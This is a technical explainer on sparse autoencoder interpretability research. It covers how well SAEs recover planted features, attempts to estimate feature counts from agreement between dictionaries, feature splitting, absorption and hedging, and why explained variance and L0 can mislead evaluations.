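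Ghosh and colleagues formalize this argument by proving that, as the amount of data grows, the SAE trained on less data converges to the reference and the two matchings agree with probability approaching 1. The proof assumes that every optimal solution to the training objective has the same features, that training finds such a solution, and that the right matching beats all others by a fixed margin. Agreement requires only that margin and does not guarantee a minimum cosine at a finite amount of data, so agreement can be high even when recovery is poor.

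Two latents can respond to unrelated text even when both matchings pair them. One comparison used automatically written descriptions of matched latents from ReLU SAEs and included only pairs on which both matchings agreed. In a pair whose average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair between 0.8 and 1, both responded to comparative adjectives, often followed by "than".

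The two SAEs may also have shared their random starting weights, since the experiment varied only the training data. In two of the three published examples, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents if the starting weights were unrelated. Latents that start with the same weights can remain each other's closest match in both the encoder and the decoder even after they have learned different things. One of these same-index pairs had an average cosine below 0.2, and one latent responded to the word "average" while the other responded to mathematical formatting. Training the smaller SAEs from different starting weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the data.

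## Estimating the number of true features from agreement between dictionaries

On a real language model, experimenters have no planted features to compare with and don't know how many features to look for. In 2022, Conjecture suggested comparing learned dictionaries with each other instead. An SAE can go wrong in many ways, but there should be only one correct set of directions, so if two SAEs start from different random weights and learn the same directions, they have probably both found the true ones. Agreement should be highest when the dictionary width equals the number of true features, so the width with the highest agreement is an estimate of that number.

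### Comparing each dictionary with the wider ones

Conjecture trained SAEs at many widths and L1 penalties, then used MMCS to score each dictionary against every wider one. The smaller dictionary took the place of the planted features, so each of its latents was matched to the most similar latent in the larger one. If there were several wider dictionaries, the researchers averaged the scores.

If the smaller dictionary has the right width, both dictionaries should contain every true feature, and the MMCS should be close to 1. MMCS ignores the wider dictionary's spare latents. If the smaller dictionary is too narrow, it has to blend correlated features or keep only the most common ones, and the researchers expected its score to be lower. If it is too wide, it has spare latents of its own. Most of these die and stay in arbitrary directions, so they have no close match in the wider dictionary,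 and the score falls.

The table shows this pattern for an idealised version of the toy data, with 512 true features in 256 dimensions. Each row compares a dictionary with one twice as wide. The calculation assumes that every live latent is perfect once there are enough of them, and that spare latents point in random directions.

| Width of the smaller dictionary | Score if narrow SAEs blend features | Score if narrow SAEs copy the commonest features |
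|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2,048 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Agreement peaks at 512 only if narrow SAEs blend features. If they copy the most common features exactly, agreement is perfect at every width up to 512, and the experimenter has to look for the drop after that. Narrow SAEs on real data probably do some of both, so agreement would rise only gradually toward the peak.

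Counting close matches would be more informative than averaging over all latents. In both columns, the number of latents with a near-perfect counterpart is 512 at width 512 and at every larger width. The mean falls only because it includes more unmatched latents as width grows.

### Dead latents and flat regions of the loss

On the toy data, Conjecture found the predicted peak at the right dictionary width and at a suitable L1 penalty. It also tested two other signals that don't require knowing the planted features, so that an experimenter could check the signals against each other.

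One indicator was the number of dead latents. On the toy data, almost no latents died when there were no more latents than features, presumably because each had something useful to represent. Latents began to die when the dictionary was too wide or the penalty too strong. Among the SAEs without dead latents, the widest one with the strongest penalty had 512 latents and a penalty coefficient of 0.177, both in the range where recovery was best.

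The other signal, "loss stickiness", came from the two parts of the training loss. As the penalty grew, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant over a range of penalty values and then jumped. The L1 loss also had a flat stretch, then dropped to zero when no latent fired. Recovery was high where the two flat stretches overlapped. A dictionary that was too narrow had no such overlap, because any increase in sparsity made its reconstruction worse.

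The number of dead latents is harder to interpret in newer SAEs. TopK training usually adds a loss term that revives dead latents, so the number partly depends on the strength of that term.

### The estimate of 100,000 features

Conjecture then applied all three measurements to a language model it had trained, which had six layers and 31 million parameters. It trained the SAEs on activations in the model's second MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. These activations had 1,024 dimensions, and the widest SAE had 102,400 latents.

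The three signals did not give a consistent estimate. No latents died even at the largest width, which would imply more than 102,400 features if this signal worked as it did on the toy data. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and was flat around 32,000, but it had no clear peak. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4.

An agreement of 0.4 is hard to interpret. Uniformly random directions would score about 0.14 at this size, so the SAEs did learn something in common. But MLP activations are mostly positive, so learned directions may be similar even when they represent different things. Scores were somewhat higher along a narrow band of settings that extended to the largest widths tested, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the band continued to larger widths.

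The researchers took the absence of dead latents as "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features. That is about 100 per dimension of the MLP activations, or 400 per dimension of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. They warned that noise in the data could also keep latents alive. In the first layer, some latents did die at a dictionary width of about 10,000, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

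Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific number, because many people took it more seriously than the caveats warranted. He strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained long enough.

The same researchers tried again on a much smaller model, whose MLP activations had 64 dimensions. The new plots resembled those from toy data much more closely, and *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023) gives a very tentative estimate of 512 to 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension. The researchers labelled some latents by hand and estimated that roughly 600 had a single, easily described meaning, such as a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

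This result is more plausible, but it depends on judging by eye that two sets of plots look alike. The toy data had also changed, to 512 features in 64 dimensions. The slides accompanying *Minor sparse coding update* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge) list 31 latents from a random sample, and the researchers marked six of them as having, or possibly having, several unrelated meanings. An SAE that had recovered the true features should have few such latents.

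The slides also mark loss stickiness as "deprecated". The researchers had found it hard to distinguish full from partial recovery with it, and they disliked how they had combined the two losses. Tristan Hume, commenting on the 2022 report from Anthropic, described a similar problem. His team's loss curves had clear elbows on synthetic data, but they had found none on real data.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time. Reconstruction error fell at every step, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The gains shrank gradually, so these later measurements also have no elbow to mark the width at which the SAE had learned everything.

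### Two humps in the best matches

An average agreement of 0.4 could mean that all the latents match moderately well, or that some match closely and the others only by chance. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs found the second pattern in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), where they repeated the language-model tests after replicating the toy experiments. Their transformer had six layers and 128-dimensional MLP activations, and the SAEs again learned from the second layer.

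For each latent in a smaller dictionary, they took the highest cosine similarity with any latent in a larger one. The distribution had one peak near 1, where the two SAEs had learned almost the same direction, and another between about 0.25 and 0.4, the range for random directions in 128 dimensions. Robert Huben's simulation with random vectors produced the same peak at lower cosines.

The share of latents in each hump changed with width across six SAEs on this transformer, whose widths doubled from 256 to 8,192 latents. At width 256, only 7 latents had a best cosine below 0.5. At width 4,096, fewer than a quarter of the latents were in the upper hump. The 8,192-latent dictionary served only as a reference for the others because there was no wider one to compare it with.

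There were 249 close matches at width 256. The count was still rising at width 4,096, where it was below 1,024, although the share of close matches had fallen. Under the 2022 argument, the count should have levelled off at the number of true features. The method therefore gives only a lower bound of several hundred features for this transformer.

Latents from the 1,024-latent dictionary that had a near-copy in the 2,048-latent dictionary usually had one in the 4,096-latent dictionary too. This is good evidence that those directions reflect something in the activations. It doesn't explain the lower hump, which could contain dead latents, latents fitted to noise, or real features that the larger SAE missed. Cunningham and Riggs found that many latents in the wider dictionaries never fired.

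Unlike Conjecture, the replication also did not divide the L1 penalty by the dictionary width. The same penalty then worked over a broad range of widths, and the diagonal lines in the original plots of width against penalty disappeared.

Longer training raised the agreement between dictionaries, but slowly, so it was unclear from the replication whether the SAEs would eventually converge. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random start, trained on 128-dimensional activations from a transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss was flat by epoch 20, but agreement was still no better than between random dictionaries. For a TopK SAE, agreement then rose for more than a thousand epochs and levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random score.

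The random score was therefore about 0.30, and the corrected agreement was 0.61. Anyone who stopped training when the loss flattened would have concluded that the dictionaries shared nothing. So low agreement can result from too little training rather than the wrong width, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Splitting and stitching

The 2022 argument also assumes that a wider SAE keeps the same features and adds spare latents. Wider SAEs often split a feature into several more specific ones instead, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's 2023 work, in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII within base64 text. If splitting continues as the dictionary grows, the number of features depends on how finely the experimenter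 wants to divide them.

Leask and colleagues tested what the additional latents in a wider SAE contribute. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from the wider SAE into the narrower one, adding its contribution to the reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information the narrow SAE lacked, and if the error rises, the narrow SAE already represented the same thing, which the stitched version now counts twice.

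Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they called a latent "novel" if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. Inserting novel latents into the narrower SAE mostly reduced the error, while inserting reconstruction latents mostly increased it. For reconstruction latents, they removed the similar latents from the narrower SAE before inserting the new ones. Repeating the two steps, inserting novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents, turned an SAE of width 768 into one of width 12,288, and the error fell on average at each step.

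In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents (about 43 per cent) were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower SAE had a cosine of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error was 2.70 when this latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active, so the narrower SAE was missing something this latent captured. By Conjecture's argument, a dictionary that is too narrow should show this pattern.

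Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE at once, which feature splitting can't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that wide SAEs also combine features. Suppose each input is a circle, square or triangle in one of three colours. Six latents, one for each shape and each colour, can describe every input with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and sparsity training favours this because only one latent is active per input.

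The cross-width estimate gives the wrong count in this example. If colour and shape always have equal strength and all six directions are perpendicular, "blue square" has cosine 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". A six-latent dictionary therefore scores only 0.71 against the nine-latent one. Two SAEs that learned the nine combinations would score 1, so the score would peak at nine latents, even though the data have six underlying features.

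To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about 4 for each of the 49,152 directions. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people and German, among others. When a language model was given descriptions of the parts and five candidate latents, it picked the right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

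The decomposition into simpler parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so a direction for Einstein could still be a real feature that partly overlaps with "scientist". But the result makes it doubtful that more latents simply mean a larger number of basic features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

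### Agreement between random starts

PW-MCC measures only whether training is repeatable, without searching for the right width. Song and colleagues train the same SAE design on the same data several times, changing only the random start. They pair the latents of two runs one to one, average the absolute cosines as for GT-MCC, and then average over all pairs of runs. The runs have equal widths, so every latent counts exactly once, including dead and duplicate ones.

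In their test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, PW-MCC and GT-MCC rose and fell together during training and ended at similar values. This agreement is encouraging for the TopK SAE, which ended near 1 on both scores. For the standard SAE, both final scores were about what random directions would get, so they would have been similar whether or not one score predicts the other.

Song and colleagues also varied the number of latents relative to the number of planted features, with all features equally common and eight active on each input.

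| Latents | Planted features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents, an SAE has several near-copies of some features, and different runs end up with different ones. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. A rough calculation shows how PW-MCC can fall below GT-MCC. If each run has a copy of every feature at cosine 0.95, and their errors are unrelated, two copies of the same feature have a cosine of about 0.90. The 80 spare latents in each run, which GT-MCC leaves out, must then match at an average cosine of about 0.64 to bring PW-MCC down to 0.77.

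With 80 latents for 800 features, the runs can't all learn the same features unless something leads them to the same choice. Two SAEs that each copied 80 features at random would share only about 8. To reach a PW-MCC of 0.60, the other 72 pairs of latents would need an average cosine of about 0.56. Much of the agreement therefore has to come from partial overlaps or chance, and the chance level depends on the dimension. In a high-dimensional space, two such SAEs would have a perfect GT-MCC but a PW-MCC not far above chance.

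A low PW-MCC can thus result from too many latents, too few latents, or too little training, among other causes. Like GT-MCC, it also falls when an SAE uses too many or too few active latents, and Song and colleagues propose using it to help choose the number of active latents. This use is more modest than estimating the number of features, and it is better supported because the experimenter compares SAEs of the same width.

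### Common features agree more

Equal frequencies are unrealistic for language, where a few concepts are common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 planted features into 10 groups of 80 and gave the SAE 80 latents. The features in each input came from a single group, and the most common group appeared ten times as often as the rarest.

The number of latents the SAE gave each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so common groups got more than their share. The most common group appears on 34 per cent of inputs, and by that formula it gets 47 per cent of the latents, about 38, while the rarest gets one or two. GT-MCC was also higher for common groups. One SAE can therefore have plenty of latents for some kinds of feature and almost none for others, so no single width is right for all of them.

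Song and colleagues found the same pattern on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens and paired latents across independent runs. The table groups the pairs by how often their latents fire.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine between matched latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
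| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Random directions at this size would score about 0.15, so even the rarest group is well above chance. But its cosines vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and some pairs are probably unrelated.

Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar meanings, as judged by a language model. Song and colleagues automatically generated a description of each latent and had the model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average used only 20 pairs, but the trend held across all five groups they tested.

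### Thirty per cent or 0.80

The overall PW-MCC for TopK on Pythia-160M was about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across random initialisations. They saw substantial disagreement in several layers of three models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs.

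A percentage of shared features depends on a rule for when two latents count as the same, while PW-MCC averages the cosines of all matched pairs. If every matched pair had a cosine of 0.8, PW-MCC would be 0.80, but the percentage of shared features would be 100 with a cut-off of 0.7 and zero with a cut-off of 0.9.

The choice of score probably does not explain the whole gap. About 83 per cent of the matched pairs in the Pythia experiment had cosines above 0.58, so a moderate cut-off would still have given a share far above 30 per cent. The SAEs of Paulo and Belrose were eight times as wide, so they could contain many more rare features, which agree least. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. That supports their claim that high agreement is attainable, but 0.80 is a best case, and an ordinary SAE would score lower.

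The two papers also differ on which design is most repeatable, and a different cut-off can't easily explain that. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the random start than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with TopK and BatchTopK. The Qwen experiment of Chen and colleagues supported Paulo and Belrose's finding. Training length may explain part of the difference. In the Pythia experiment, some designs, such as BatchTopK, started with low agreement and were still improving when training ended, so the ranking could depend on when training stopped.

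Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that a stable decomposition is more useful, and that researchers should measure stability instead of assuming it can't be achieved. Both positions fit the data. A latent that appears in every run is a better basis for an explanation than one that appears once, whether or not it is one of the model's true features.

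### Agreeing on the wrong directions

Two SAEs can agree perfectly and both be wrong, because they are trained on the same data with the same loss, and that loss can favour the same mistake in both.

In the four-feature example, if e₃ and e₄ always fired together with equal strength, every run would learn the merged latent w₃. These latents would match across runs with cosine 1, although no run had found e₃ or e₄ separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no training objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless the researcher adds further assumptions.

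Absorption has the same effect even when the data contain enough information to separate the features. In the dog and golden retriever example, two runs that both found the absorbed solution would have a PW-MCC of 1 and a GT-MCC of 0.85.

Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound for GT-MCC because agreement between runs didn't exceed recovery in their synthetic tests. The planted features in those tests fired independently or in groups from which the generator drew at random, so no small set of features always fired together. The cases above show that the bound doesn't hold in general. The 2026 paper also notes that consistent features may still give unfaithful explanations, and recommends using PW-MCC alongside other tests.

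The weak point of this method is its assumption that only one dictionary is correct. Besides the spark condition, the uniqueness theorems require data with a wide range of feature combinations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that features in a trained network tend to occur together, so the data may lack the combinations needed to separate them. Agreement between SAEs trained on different data, or with different objectives, would be stronger evidence than agreement between random starts, because the runs would share fewer biases.

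Sharkey later raised a different doubt, about whether the directions SAEs find are the right things to count. These directions are separable in the activations, but they may not be the units the network computes with, and he thought the learned features were probably too fine-grained. If so, even an accurate count of separable directions would not be the number the experimenter wanted.

### Counting latents for a task

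Shi and colleagues distinguish the width of an SAE, which the experimenter chooses, from the unknown number of features in the layer. They also say that counting the latents that fire measures how much of the dictionary the SAE uses, but that identifying those latents with the model's features requires further evidence.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses the narrower question of which latents carry information about a particular label, such as the topic of a text. It adapts model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that creates a synthetic copy of each latent's activations. The copy keeps the latent's correlations with the other latents but has no connection to the label. A latent passes if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. The experimenter sets the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong choices among the latents that pass.

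This method gives a count with a known error rate, which agreement between dictionaries doesn't provide. But it counts useful latents, not true features, so a feature that the SAE has split into three latents could be counted three times. The method also tests only the latents with the highest average activation, because an SAE has too many latents to estimate all their correlations. This would often exclude rare features, on which different runs already agree least.

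## Good reconstruction and sparsity with poor recovery

Researchers who train SAEs on a real language model often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at the same L0. On planted data, a dictionary that mixes or misses the planted features can have lower error at the same L0 than one that contains them exactly. Sometimes the wrong dictionary also has a lower training loss than the correct one. In other experiments, nobody has established whether the loss or the training procedure causes the poor recovery.

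### Sparsity pressure and absorption

In the dog and golden retriever example, the parent's latent in the absorbed dictionary is inactive on the 40 inputs where the child fires, and the child's latent adds both directions there. Both the absorbed and correct dictionaries reconstruct all 100 inputs exactly, so only the pressure towards sparsity can distinguish them.

| | Correct dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
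|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Average total activation | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| Average squared error if only one latent may fire | 0.4 | 0 |

An L1 penalty is proportional to the total activation. On the 40 shared inputs, the absorbed child latent fires at √2, or about 1.41, whereas the two correct latents fire at 1 each, for a total of 2. The absorbed dictionary therefore has the lower loss however weak the penalty is. It also has the lower loss in a TopK SAE with k = 1, because the correct dictionary has to drop one of the two directions on every shared input. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct everything and have the same TopK loss.

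The two dictionaries have equal error, but the absorbed one has a lower L0, so an experimenter comparing them on these metrics would choose it. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) attribute absorption to the sparsity part of the loss and say that it gets worse as SAEs get wider. A wider SAE has room for more specific latents, each of which can take over part of a general feature.

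### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrow SAEs have a different fault, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. If an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated feature, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of the correlated feature into that latent.

The smallest case has one latent and two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, which fire with strength 1. The feature f₂ fires only when f₁ does. Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction of length one, at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. The squared error is sin²θ on an input with f₁ alone and 1 − sin 2θ on an input with both. If f₁ fires alone on 30 per cent of inputs and both fire on 10 per cent, then:

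expected error = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points exactly along f₁ has an error of 0.1, but the error is lowest at about 17 degrees from f₁. The table gives this case and one where the two features fire together more often than f₁ fires alone.

| f₁ alone | Both | Error of a latent along f₁ | Lowest error | Best latent's cosines with f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.96 and 0.29 |
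| 10% | 30% | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.76 and 0.65 |

Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found that a mixture of the features minimized it each time. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum. Because f₂ never appears without f₁, the mixed latent fires no more often than an unmixed one would.

They also trained one-latent SAEs on four kinds of data, and a simple rule predicts the results. If the latent fires whenever f₁ does, then to minimise the squared error it should add f₂ in proportion to how much more often f₂ fires when f₁ is on than when f₁ is off. The constant offset that many SAEs add to their reconstruction can supply the rest.

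| Relation between the features | f₂ fires when f₁ is on | f₂ fires when f₁ is off | Difference | What the trained latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | f₁ alone |
| f₂ needs f₁ | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

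In the independent case, the constant offset contained f₂ with a magnitude of 0.2, equal to its firing rate. In the parent-child case, the latent's cosine with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁, and the angle formula above predicts 0.24. A strong L1 penalty removed the positive mixture because a latent containing f₂ also fires on inputs where f₂ appears alone. The penalty had no effect on the negative mixture, which doesn't make the latent fire more often.

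With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly when they were only correlated. When the features were parent and child, adding the second latent replaced hedging with absorption. Hedging tilts a latent's encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, whereas absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction correct.

Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct each input from their first few latents as well as from the full dictionary. This discourages absorption, but it makes each group of early latents behave like a very narrow SAE, and Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs as a result.

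They also looked for hedging in language models. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on 250 million more. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same additional tokens. If the old latents contained parts of other features, they should lose those parts once new latents can represent those features. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with the movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, this measure fell steeply as the width increased from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero. It doesn't show whether the parts that moved were features of the language model, since the new latents may also be mixtures.

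### An L0 below that of the data

An SAE can have a latent for every planted feature and still mix features if it is allowed too few active latents per input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features fired with random correlations, at rates ranging from 34.5 down to 5 per cent, and about 11 were active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

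The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the planted features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

The low-L0 SAE nevertheless reconstructed inputs better than an SAE built from the planted directions and also limited to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 new inputs, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the one with the correct dictionary had 4.88. With only 5 active latents for about 11 active features, the correct dictionary has to leave out more than half of the features. A mixed latent reduces the error by also covering part of a missing feature that often fires along with its own.

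A smaller experiment rules out an unlucky starting point as the cause of poor recovery. It had five features, two of them active on average, and one of the five was correlated with the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the exact planted solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent can reduce the error by moving towards mixed latents.

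In a language model with thousands of correlated features, these correlations would put many small wrong components into each latent. For example, a latent for French poetry might have a negative Harry Potter component because the two topics rarely appear together.

They also drew the usual plot of error against L0 for the 50-feature data. Below an L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error than the SAE with the correct dictionary. This plot would lead researchers to reject a training method that always returned the true features.

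Correcting the L0 later in training may not help if it starts too low. An SAE learned the planted features when its L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 during training, but when the L0 rose from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

"Sparse but Wrong" proposes a warning sign that doesn't require planted features, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share components of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest at the right L0. In the toy data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 the method selected coincided with the best sparse-probing scores. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

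That conclusion is harder to apply to narrow SAEs. On the toy data, the SAE had one latent per feature, so the data's L0 was the right target. On the public benchmark, where the SAEs lack latents for most features, the L0 that gave the best detection F1 was usually well below the data's L0 of 34.

### What an explained variance of 0.67 is worth

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the right width (3,200 latents) and the right L0 (20). When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each had an explained variance of about 0.67. The researchers say most people would read this as reasonably strong reconstruction. Yet these SAEs found almost none of the features.

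A rough calculation suggests that 0.67 is a poor score on this data. Take 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and, for any input, pick the 20 closest to it. They have an average cosine of about 0.28 with the input. Their sum has a length of about 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the input. The leftover parts point in random directions, so they partly cancel and give a length of about 4.3 across it. With the best scaling, the share of the input's squared length that this sum explains is:

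5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.63

So a dictionary that has learned nothing can explain about 63 per cent of the variance here if its encoder picks the closest directions and scales them sensibly.

The planted dictionary would not do much better with an ordinary one-pass encoder. A latent that projects the input onto its feature's direction gets a signal of about 1 when the feature is on, plus or minus about 0.5 of interference from the other active features. Latents for the 3,180 inactive features get the same interference, and there are so many of them that about 13 of the 20 highest readings would belong to features that are off. A similar estimate puts the explained variance at around 0.7. The gap in explained variance between recovering none of the features and recovering all of them is then only about 0.07, so explained variance can hardly measure recovery in this setting.

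The estimate also implies that the TopK SAE, which recovered nearly all the directions, probably still fired many wrong latents on each input.

When a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. The common features that all of them found accounted for most of the variance. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common ones.

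### The TopK exception

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of exactly 20 latents for every input, which they think leaves training less room to find other ways of representing the data. BatchTopK, by contrast, can use 30 latents for one input and 10 for another.

TopK's better recovery can't come from a closer match to the data, because the number of planted features varies between inputs, typically from about 15 to 25, and only BatchTopK can follow this variation. BatchTopK may instead give more latents to the inputs with the largest norms. This lowers the total error whether or not the dictionary is right, which may weaken the pressure towards the planted directions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the designs may also differ in other details of training.

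TopK did worse than a plain ReLU SAE in several of the tests by Choi and colleagues, but it was again the best of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 20 | MMCS, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | MMCS, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
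| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as confirming that SAEs can have high explained variance and low recovery. The absolute scores support this, since a BatchTopK SAE with an explained variance of 0.89 has an MMCS below 0.5. However, explained variance and MMCS put the four designs in the same order at an L0 of 20. At an L0 of 100, the only difference is that JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied on both metrics, swap places. Explained variance would therefore have been a good guide for choosing among these designs.

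Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage extends to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared a fully trained TopK SAE with versions whose encoder or decoder they fixed at random values or kept close to its random start. The restricted versions were competitive with the fully trained one on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing, so the researchers call TopK's success on planted data an artifact of the simple setup.

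This inference is weak. The paper's main argument is that these four scores can't show that an SAE has found true features. If so, a small margin on the same scores can't show that the TopK SAE failed to find them. We don't know whether TopK recovers more features than the other designs in a language model.

### Directions that barely move

The same researchers suggest that SAEs trained on language models may reconstruct well without recovering features because they get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to nearly random directions. When they trained a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of the training steps, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. By the end of training it was 0.86.

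This is why they built the control, whose decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random initial values. They also tried stricter limits.

| Decoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
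| Cosine with start at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Even directions that could turn at most 18 degrees explained 69 per cent of the variance. Shi and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that an SAE can score well on such evaluations even when its directions barely move from their random starting points.

Explained variance nevertheless separated the trained SAEs from the restricted ones most reliably. Across two language models and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so noise could explain why some differences were not significant.

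### When design rankings reverse

The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives a less favourable picture of reconstruction, on data that copies more of the structure of language. Its generator draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds are set so that firing rates follow a power law, as word frequencies do. The benchmark arranges 10,880 features in 128 trees of 85, in which each parent has four children for three generations. Two children of the same parent never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. Another 5,504 features stand outside the trees.

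The researchers trained five SAE designs on 200 million inputs each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and detection F1 but reconstructed the inputs poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on both recovery measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between, with nearly equal scores. This pattern held when they changed the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees.

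The Matryoshka result occurs because training gives up some accuracy in the full reconstruction to meet the extra requirement of reconstructing from the early latents.

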